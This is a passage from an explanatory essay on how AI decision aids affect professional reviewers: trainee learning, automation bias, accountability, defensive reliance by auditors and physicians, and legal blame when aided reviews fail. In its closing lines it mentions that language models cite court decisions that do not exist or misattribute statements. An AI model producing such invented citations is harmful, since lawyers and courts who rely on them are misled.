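| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who received a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who heard only whether they were right, but people who received the explanation alone learned about as much as those who got full feedback. Repeating the third experiment with new participants produced the same pattern.

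The likely reason is that the explanation left people part of the task to do. A person who reads that avocados are rich in fat still has to find the avocado and decide which meal has more fat, and so uses the fact. When the aid also names the meal, the person can answer without reading the explanation. Leaving out the recommendation didn't seem to reduce accuracy at the time, but with only two meals to choose from, the fact almost reveals the answer. In a difficult diagnosis, a doctor given only a list of relevant findings would have much more left to do.

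The second experiment suggests that an attempt, an error and a correction may not be enough for learning. Participants who answered alone and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those told only whether they were right. Those who answered alone and were then told whether they were right, with the same explanation, learned far more. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answer more closely than optional advice, or may simply have accepted or rejected the recommended meal. They had told participants that the AI was "right most of the time but not always", so participants could not be sure they were wrong when it disagreed with them. A trainee may similarly learn more from a supervisor who knows the diagnosis than from an aid that might be wrong.

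The participants were lay people who typically spent a few minutes on the test, and nobody checked what they remembered later. The screen design may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other AI versions. The AI was always right, so the experiments couldn't show whether people who learn more from an aid's explanations also learn more of its mistakes.

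### Explanations that anticipate a misconception

An aid that recommends answers may still teach if its explanations address what the person is likely to get wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024) tested this with a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates, though many people would choose resistance training.

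Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on other people's unaided choices to predict the mistake a person was likely to make. Their aid then compared that choice with the better one, explaining, for example, that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything that makes Pilates suitable.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups and analysed the results of 628. Each person judged five characters alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The table gives accuracy on the last five, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

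| Help on the 14 middle cases | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, compared with the predicted mistake | 47% |
| Own choice first, then recommendation compared with that choice | 43% |
| Recommendation, compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| None | 32% |

The eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations is statistically significant, and people were not significantly less accurate while they had the aid. It is less clear that predicting the mistake produced the advantage, because the difference from a random alternative could be due to chance. The comparison with no help also slightly favors the AI, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help.

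The better explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. In those cases the alternative on the screen was an even worse exercise, which made the AI's wrong answer look good by comparison. The AI was wrong in about four of the 14 middle cases, and each time its explanation supported the wrong answer. The final test doesn't measure separately what people learned from these cases and from the others.

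People's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned. If the same is true of trainees in the professions, supervisors can't rely on them to notice when they are falling behind.

### What studies of trainees have tested

Most studies of trainees who use AI measure only the work they do with it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently could not tell good influence from bad. The weakest students improved most, but they were revising answers to the same case. The study did not test students on a later case without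 AI, so we don't know whether they had become better at diagnosis.

Evidence on radiology residents is even more limited. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions, but the experiment didn't test them without AI afterwards. Wu's account of never-skilling is an argument based on how radiologists learn, and she says AI's effect on trainees' learning and independence still needs study.

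The evidence is better in law. Early experiments by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, including *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025), measured how well law students worked with AI but did not test what they could do once the AI was taken away. Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota added that test in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). About 100 second- and third-year students took part in the randomised trial, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They first wrote a memo that drew together the law from a set of materials, and later tasks included multiple-choice questions.

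TaxProf Blog reports that using AI early did not interfere with students' later comprehension of the material. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who had used AI early performed better later, even without it. Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the governing law.

This is evidence against the view that a ready answer always prevents learning. But the later tasks belonged to the same project, so a student with a clearer memo had a better grasp of the law they were about to apply. The result does not show whether that student could draw together the next set of materials alone, which is what matters for never-skilling. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) also notes that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the long-term effects on learning remain unknown.

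The closest test of expert review is *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), in which the economist David Autor and researchers at Google randomly assigned 133 practising patent attorneys at 11 American firms to work with or without AI for three months. On day 90, patent drafts written with AI were 0.38 standard deviations better, and junior attorneys, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior ones. All the attorneys then reviewed and marked up a patent document without AI. Senior attorneys who had worked with AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not. Junior attorneys who had worked with AI did no better on average than other juniors, and their scores varied more.

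A firm that looked only at drafts would therefore conclude that AI was helping its juniors most. One possible reason for the difference is that senior attorneys already knew enough to criticise the AI's drafts, so each draft gave them practice in reviewing. The physician Rachael Bedard describes a similar contrast between herself and doctors who are still training in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026). She writes that she has mastered what doctors do and mainly needs help keeping up with the facts.

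The result for juniors is uncertain because only 24 of them did the unaided review, and only seven of those had worked without AI. It also doesn't show that AI made them worse. Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool, although the finding about juniors doesn't help it sell AI.

### What happens to apprenticeship

Junior professionals have traditionally learned by doing routine work, such as reviewing contracts, and having a senior correct it. When AI takes over that work, the firm still gets its reviewed contracts and may not notice that juniors are missing the practice and correction.

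How much learning trainees lose depends on what AI takes over. In a hypothetical firm, a junior lawyer reviews 400 contracts a year and a senior corrects one in ten, so the junior receives 40 corrections. The firm then lets AI clear the 300 easiest contracts. If the senior corrects a quarter of the remaining 100, the junior still receives 25 corrections, which may be more instructive. But if AI also proposes answers for the hard contracts, the number of corrections might drop to five.

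The junior gets 15 fewer corrections a year because the AI clears the easy contracts, and another 20 fewer because it supplies ready answers. Reading hundreds of those ordinary contracts would also have taught the junior to notice an odd clause. Wu makes the same point about radiologists, who learn what disease looks like partly by seeing thousands of normal scans.

Firms also have little financial reason to protect this training. AI saves them money immediately, while a well-trained junior takes years to pay off and may leave for a competitor. Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 with the best prompts outperformed the average student with access to it, and they suggest that removing people entirely may become advantageous for some tasks. A firm that does so can hire senior lawyers who trained elsewhere, but not if every firm does the same. Rinta-Kahila, who studied the Finnish accountants,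 told Lenharo that without hands-on experience, future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work.

Some skills do become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. The precedent would apply to expert review only if AI became reliable enough that nobody had to check it.

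### What training bodies propose

Law and medical schools mostly want students to learn to work both with and without AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) aims to ensure that students can think independently of AI, through teaching and assessment that remain effective when AI is widely available, and to train them to use it responsibly. The University of Texas law school changed its AI policy to prevent skill loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). The Association of American Medical Colleges has published national AI competencies for learners. Speakers at its November 2026 meeting urged schools to concentrate on physicians' distinctively human skills, according to the association's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026). Those skills matter to patients,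 but learning them won't by itself enable a doctor to spot a wrong diagnosis.

Wu proposes that radiology residents interpret a scan before seeing the AI's assessment, and that they study cases the AI got wrong. Residents would again practice interpreting scans themselves, and studying the AI's mistakes should make them less likely to absorb them. But Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment suggests that answering first may teach little if the only feedback is another opinion that might be wrong. Residents would probably learn more if a supervisor or a later biopsy result settled their disagreements with the AI.

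De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly used single sessions to test aids that encourage reflection. He argues that withholding the AI's suggestion may help a novice build independent reasoning, but that people who see the same prompts every day may start to answer them without thinking. They might also come to reflect only when software prompts them, which a test with the prompts still on the screen would not reveal. Training programmes would need to follow residents for months or years to find out how such aids affect their skills.

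## How having to answer for a decision changes the reviewer's work

Employers can also try to change how reviewers use an aid by making them answer for their decisions. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". A reviewer who expects questions may check the aid more carefully, or may choose the decision that is easier to defend.

### Answering for the result or for the method

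Under outcome accountability, a reviewer answers for the result. A radiologist, for example, would have to account for a missed cancer but not for how they read the scan. Under process accountability, the reviewer answers for the method, so the radiologist would have to explain how they read the scan even if the diagnosis was right.

A reviewer who answers for results should check the aid wherever a check is likely to change the result. But if the aid is usually more accurate than they are, they may do best by accepting its answers. They may also never have to account for a missed cancer that takes years to appear. A reviewer who answers for the method has a reason to check every case, because an inspector could ask about any of them, but they might satisfy the inspector by doing the checks without much thought.

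*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately. It had no such advantage on complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. An auditor adding up separate warning signs on a loan is doing something like the simple task, while a radiologist deciding whether an irregular edge matters, given the shape and density around it, is doing something closer to the complex one.

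Having to justify judgments may not help people even on simple tasks. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen thought it might help on simple tasks and hurt on complex ones, but found neither effect.

### Accountability in a flight simulator

The best-known experiment on accountability and automated aids is *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes the task as it ran in a related experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map. An automated aid told half of them when to respond. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for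 another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch its errors by checking the gauges and map.

In the 2000 study, some students had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses. Others had to answer for a narrower part of the task, such as tracking the target or responding quickly, and a comparison group did not have to answer for any of it. Having to answer for overall performance or accuracy reduced errors of both omission and commission, but having to answer for tracking or speed did not.

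Outcome accountability can lead reviewers to check an aid's output more if the aid's errors count towards the outcome they answer for, such as overall performance or accuracy. By contrast, a hospital that makes radiologists answer for how many scans they read in an hour shouldn't expect them to catch more of the software's mistakes.

Extra effort was also unusually effective in this task. In the related experiment, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while those with it missed 2.44, so nearly all the students could have caught these events by paying attention. Radiologists have no gauge that is always right, so looking harder at a scan may not be enough.

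Being held accountable affected professional pilots less than the students. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what they do. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, regardless of whether they are told they will be held accountable.

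Accountability helped again in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, which gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

### Feeling responsible and working harder

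People who share a task may each feel less responsible for it and do less, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) warned that computers could erode accountability by weakening users' sense of responsibility. Feeling less responsible matters most for accuracy if it also leads reviewers to check less, and researchers have to measure the feeling and the checking separately.

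*Check the box!*, an experiment with an AI hiring dashboard, measured both. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in the dashboard's assessments for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find the errors only by opening pages about individual applicants.

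All participants received basic instructions. Some also read a warning that similar systems had made errors. Others read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Felt responsibility (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
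|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility for the decision | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Participants who read that they were responsible felt more responsible, but they didn't open significantly more pages or choose better applicants. The question about responsibility asked whether they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible. They were more inclined than the others to say that they had, though the record of their clicks barely supports this.

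The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the change in pages opened runs from about four fewer to eight more. Students in a laboratory also expect researchers to judge them, so those with only basic instructions may already have felt accountable. The warning about errors did lead people to open more pages, but most participants already chose at least four of the five right applicants, so their choices had little room to improve.

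People's reports of their own effort can be just as misleading. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid said they had tried as hard as students without it, but they missed far more of the unannounced events. They may well have tried hard at the parts of the task they were thinking about. So an employer learns little about how much reviewers check by asking whether they take responsibility or work hard.

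Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. *Check the box!* cites an experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to over-reliance as people working alone. If each person independently missed 41% of unannounced events, the rate in Skitka's experiment, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time. Crews that do no better than individuals can't be checking independently. Each member may leave the checking to the other, or both may leave it to the aid.

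Researchers still need to test whether an aid reduces effort because people feel less responsible or because checking seems unnecessary. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, did not measure effort or how responsible the doctors felt. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* sets out two experiments on a related prediction, that auditors who use generative AI will feel less motivated by the work itself and will show worse judgment on a later task.

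### Choosing the decision that is easiest to defend

Even a reviewer who checks carefully may not act on what they find. Suppose a reviewer and an aid disagree, one of them must be right, and the reviewer believes their own answer is right with probability p. If wrongly overriding the aid would bring the same criticism as wrongly following it, the reviewer should override it whenever p is above 0.5.

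But supervisors and inspectors may not treat the mistakes equally. Let O be the criticism for wrongly overriding the aid and F the criticism for wrongly following it. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected criticism overrides the aid only when (1 − p) × O is smaller than p × F, which means:

**p > O / (O + F)**

If wrongly overriding the aid brings three times as much criticism as wrongly following it, a reviewer who wants to minimize criticism will override it only when they are more than 75% sure that it is wrong. A reviewer who is 70% sure will follow it anyway. If wrongly following the aid brings three times as much criticism as wrongly overriding it, the threshold falls to 25%, and the reviewer will sometimes reject an answer that they think is probably right.

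In both cases the reviewer uses the aid defensively, giving up some accuracy for a decision that is easier to justify. An observer would count the resulting mistakes as over-reliance or under-reliance, but training the reviewer to judge the aid better would not prevent them.

Which decision is safer for a reviewer depends on who will ask them to justify it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, argues that people who must justify themselves favour their own group's preferred way of deciding. In an advertising agency, researchers might favour numbers while the creative department favours personal judgment. Similarly, a physician might find it safer to agree with the AI when answering to the managers who bought it, and safer to disagree when answering to colleagues who distrust it.

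### Auditors and evidence from AI

Auditors must document their judgments for inspectors who may read the file much later, so defensive use should be especially tempting for them. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors treat the same evidence differently when it comes from AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior associates at the four largest audit firms, who averaged four years of experience.

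The auditors reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for bad loans. Their firm's evidence suggested the allowance was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, while the firm had used all three. Some auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and others read that it came from its AI system. The researchers also varied whether the bank had updated property values by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgment. The table shows the average correction that auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

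| How the bank updated property values | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Loan officers' judgment | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors with AI evidence asked for 40% of the $28 million, while auditors with evidence from human specialists asked for 71%. Rejecting the AI's evidence meant accepting more of the client's figure, so it was the less sceptical choice.

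Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method was systematic, whether the opposing evidence came from people or AI. But this higher opinion led to clearly smaller corrections only when the opposing evidence came from AI. Defensive use could explain the pattern, since accepting a uniform method based on market data is easy to justify. The researchers attribute it instead to algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from a computer. They did not vary whether auditors had to justify their corrections, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

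The result is also somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who failed questions about the case. With all 199 participants included, the combined effect of the evidence's source and the bank's method was no longer significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it regularly may react differently.

*Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) describes two later experiments by Commerford and Jenny Ulla on valuing a patent. When the value was very uncertain, experienced auditors and business graduates relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on one that stays fixed. An auditor would probably find the fixed algorithm easier to explain to an inspector, so the need to defend a decision doesn't seem to determine every choice.

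Some auditors who reject AI may be protecting their own sense of competence. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), a client had proposed an aggressive discount rate, a figure used to value future income, and a valuation specialist always objected. The researchers varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors gave less weight to good AI-supported advice after writing about their weakest professional skills, which often included digital ones, and more weight after writing about their strongest. Moone calls the effects strong but gives no effect sizes. If threatened self-confidence is the cause, changing what inspectors ask for may not help.

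The clearest sign that auditors adjust to the person who will judge them comes from an experiment with 84 auditors, described in Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*. The auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit using material in which the researchers had planted errors that made the value too high. They gave more weight to evidence favouring the client when they had learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical and also believed that their analytics tool was more sophisticated than others. They did not do this when they believed the same tool was less sophisticated, or when the partner thought earlier audits had not been sceptical enough.

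The researchers suggest that using a sophisticated tool made auditors expect the partner to be more receptive to a conclusion that suited the client. Accountability therefore made their judgment worse, because they knew which answer the partner wanted.

### What the record encourages

Inspectors can't see how carefully an auditor thought, so they rely heavily on the audit file. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. According to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. Missing documentation counts against the firm even if the AI was right.

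Process accountability can discourage reviewers from using an accurate aid. CalCPA reports a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might demand so much documentation that defending the use of AI would cost more than checking a sample by hand. The PCAOB's *Leading with Clarity* (2025) argues that unclear rules create a compliance risk that discourages innovation. But auditors who use AI without recording it could be accused of abandoning professional judgment, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 2*.

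Different aids also leave different records of the reviewer's own decision. The table again uses the example of the auditor who wants to keep an overdue customer debt at full value.

| What the aid did | What the file shows | Easiest way to avoid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended writing the debt off | Whether the auditor followed or overrode the recommendation | Follow it |
| Criticised the valuation afterwards | The objection and whether the auditor changed the valuation | Change it, or write a brief reply |
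| Asked what would have to happen for the customer to pay | An answer or a blank | Type something plausible |

If auditors have to give a written reason only when they override the software's recommendation, following it is quicker and safer for them. If an auditor overrides a warning and the customer later fails to pay, the file will show that the auditor was warned and disagreed. If the auditor instead follows a wrong recommendation, the file may contain no reasoning, and an inspector can't tell whether the auditor checked anything.

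A question contains no recommendation for the auditor to reject, so it should create less pressure to agree. But the auditor is still under pressure to fill in the box, and after a few months may paste in the same sentence every time. An inspector can verify a specific answer, such as "the customer's parent company has guaranteed the debt". Even so, Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that writing down reasons may not improve the judgment.

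Employers can reduce the pressure to agree by asking reviewers to explain some agreements as well as overrides. Suppose an auditor follows 950 recommendations in a year and overrides 50. If the software asks for a reason after every override and after a random 5% of agreements, the auditor will explain about as many agreements as overrides. The software must not reveal which agreements need a reason until the auditor has decided, or the auditor could check only those cases carefully.

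## Who is blamed when an aided review goes wrong

The reasons a reviewer records matter most when a case goes wrong and someone looks for the person at fault. Suppose a hospital's software flags a brain scan as abnormal. A radiologist examines it, sees no bleeding and reports it as clear, but the patient has a bleed and suffers permanent brain damage. The patient could blame the radiologist who signed the report, the company that built the software, or the hospital that chose it and set the workload. Courts and professional bodies usually start with the person who signed. Experiments suggest that jurors would judge this radiologist more harshly because the software was right.

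### The radiologist, the hospital and the developer

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A reasonably careful radiologist can overlook a faint bleed, so missing one doesn't prove carelessness. But if the software flagged the bleed, that defence is weaker, because the flag suggests that the bleed was visible. In the United States, a lay jury usually settles the question after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed medical expert.

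The hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong. It may also be at fault, for example if it never tested the software on its own patients or gave radiologists more scans than they could read properly. These failings are harder to prove than the radiologist's, because the radiologist signed the report, while the patient's lawyers would have to reconstruct the hospital's decisions from contracts and staffing records.

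The developer has the best defence in this case, since its software found the bleed. Even if the software had missed it too, the developer could point out that its instructions leave the final reading to the radiologist. The labelling of the mammography software R2 ImageChecker, for example, promised no increase in missed lesions "with proper use", and a radiologist who searched less carefully because of the software had arguably not used it properly. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

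European law is becoming less favourable to developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient harmed by software won't have to prove that the developer was careless, but will still have to show that the software was defective, and missing an occasional bleed doesn't necessarily make it so. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

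### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame for something they had little power to control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. It can happen because the operator's mistake is easier to describe than the other causes, and Elish does not claim that anyone has to plan it.

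Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

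The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found problems throughout the system, including the design of the control room, but still stated in its report that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

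Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But she objects to ending the explanation there, because managers had known about the clogging for weeks and designers had left out the gauge the operators needed.

Professional reviewers fit this description to different degrees. A lawyer who files an invented citation has full control over the error, because anyone with access to a legal database can look the case up. A radiologist is better placed to catch an error than the operators were, since the original scan is on the screen and the software can't alter it. But the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist reads, whether the software's marks appear before or after the first look, and how often anyone tests the software. If those decisions make a miss more likely, blaming only the radiologist repeats the mistake Elish describes. The Finnish accountants fit the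 description more closely than the lawyer or the radiologist, because they were accountable for a step they did not know existed.

Unlike plant operators, professionals also take on responsibility knowingly and usually insure against it. Clients pay partly for a signer who will answer for the work, so it can be fair for the signer to bear most of the blame, but not when the signer could not have done the checking they promised by signing.

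### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a case like the one above. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 people read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. Everyone judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

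| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and misses something in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when the AI had found what they missed. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was involved. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did not clearly benefit, since the six-point difference could be due to chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's conclusion that failing to find something the AI found could be worse than failing without AI.

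Whether AI adds to a radiologist's legal risk overall depends on how often it finds what they miss. If the percentages for the brain bleed carried over to real verdicts, and the AI had flagged a share s of the bleeds that the radiologist missed, the average share siding with patients would be:

**72.9 × s + 50.0 × (1 − s)**

This exceeds the 56.3% without AI once s is above about 0.28. Most hospitals would want software that catches a larger share of their radiologists' misses than that, so each remaining miss would probably attract more blame. But the radiologist should also miss fewer bleeds, and so could face fewer lawsuits in total.

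Telling participants the AI's error rates helped radiologists in both situations, though less for cancer than for the bleed. The researchers suggest that reminding participants that the AI makes mistakes made them more forgiving of the radiologist's. Participants may also have thought it reasonable to dismiss a flag when half of all flags are false alarms. In the case of the bleed, they may have reasoned that it must have been hard to see, since the AI missed it and is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears.

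A radiologist who could be sued for overruling a flag has a strong reason to order further tests whenever the software flags a scan. In the invented case, that would mean calling back one healthy patient for every sick one. The ratio can be much worse with real software. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, German radiologists accepted safety-net alerts for 1,077 women, about 81% of whom did not have a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist defending a decision to reject such an alert would want the jury to hear that figure, so hospitals have a reason to measure their software's error rates and keep the results.

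The same team later tested whether changing the radiologist's workflow would change the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed despite the AI's flag. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result and still missed the bleed.

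The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order at once, so participants may have valued the independent first look or the extra work. Either way, a hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, even if they caught no more bleeds. Trials in which reviewers judged a case before seeing the AI's output have had mixed results for accuracy, and the second reading takes time from other patients. Baird also warned that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

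### When a physician rejects the AI's advice

A physician who rejects a recommended treatment makes a deliberate choice, whereas a missed finding is usually an oversight. The law has traditionally protected physicians who choose what most of their peers would. Legal scholars therefore expected that the safest way to use medical AI would be to confirm decisions already made, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Following unusual advice from the AI would be a legal risk even if the advice was better for the patient.

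*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this expectation on 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from the roughly 1,350 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

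Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. The table arranges the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received. A higher rating means less blame.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
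|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the first study, agreeing with the AI raised the physician's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommends standard care, both effects favour accepting the advice, which gives a physician worried about lawsuits a clear incentive to accept it. When the AI recommends something unusual, the two effects conflict. Physicians who then gave the standard dose were not safer, to a statistically significant degree, than those who followed the AI in any of the four groups, and the 2020 group rated them as slightly less reasonable.

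This is a problem if the AI recommends standard care for a patient who needs something else. The physician may know of a reason for an exception that isn't in the software's data, such as an earlier bad reaction, but acting on it means going against both the AI and normal practice. Good notes about the reason would probably help in a real trial, though the experiments did not test that.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The American results so far suggest that it has weakened. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 as in the 2020 study, but the AI's support was worth only 0.42 points, about a third as much. The change may not reflect a shift in public opinion, because the two studies worded the question slightly differently and only the later one is described as having asked people to imagine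 serving on the jury in a lawsuit.

None of these participants heard rival experts or argued with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. The participants also judged cases in which harm had already occurred. A physician who expects the AI's advice to injure the patient can avoid both the injury and the lawsuit by rejecting it. The experiments are still useful because lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they think a jury would do, and there are too few real verdicts about medical AI to guide them.

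### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have dealt with many cases of lawyers misusing AI. Language models can cite decisions that don't exist, or attribute statements to real decisions that don't contain them. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead a court, so judges could punish them without new laws.

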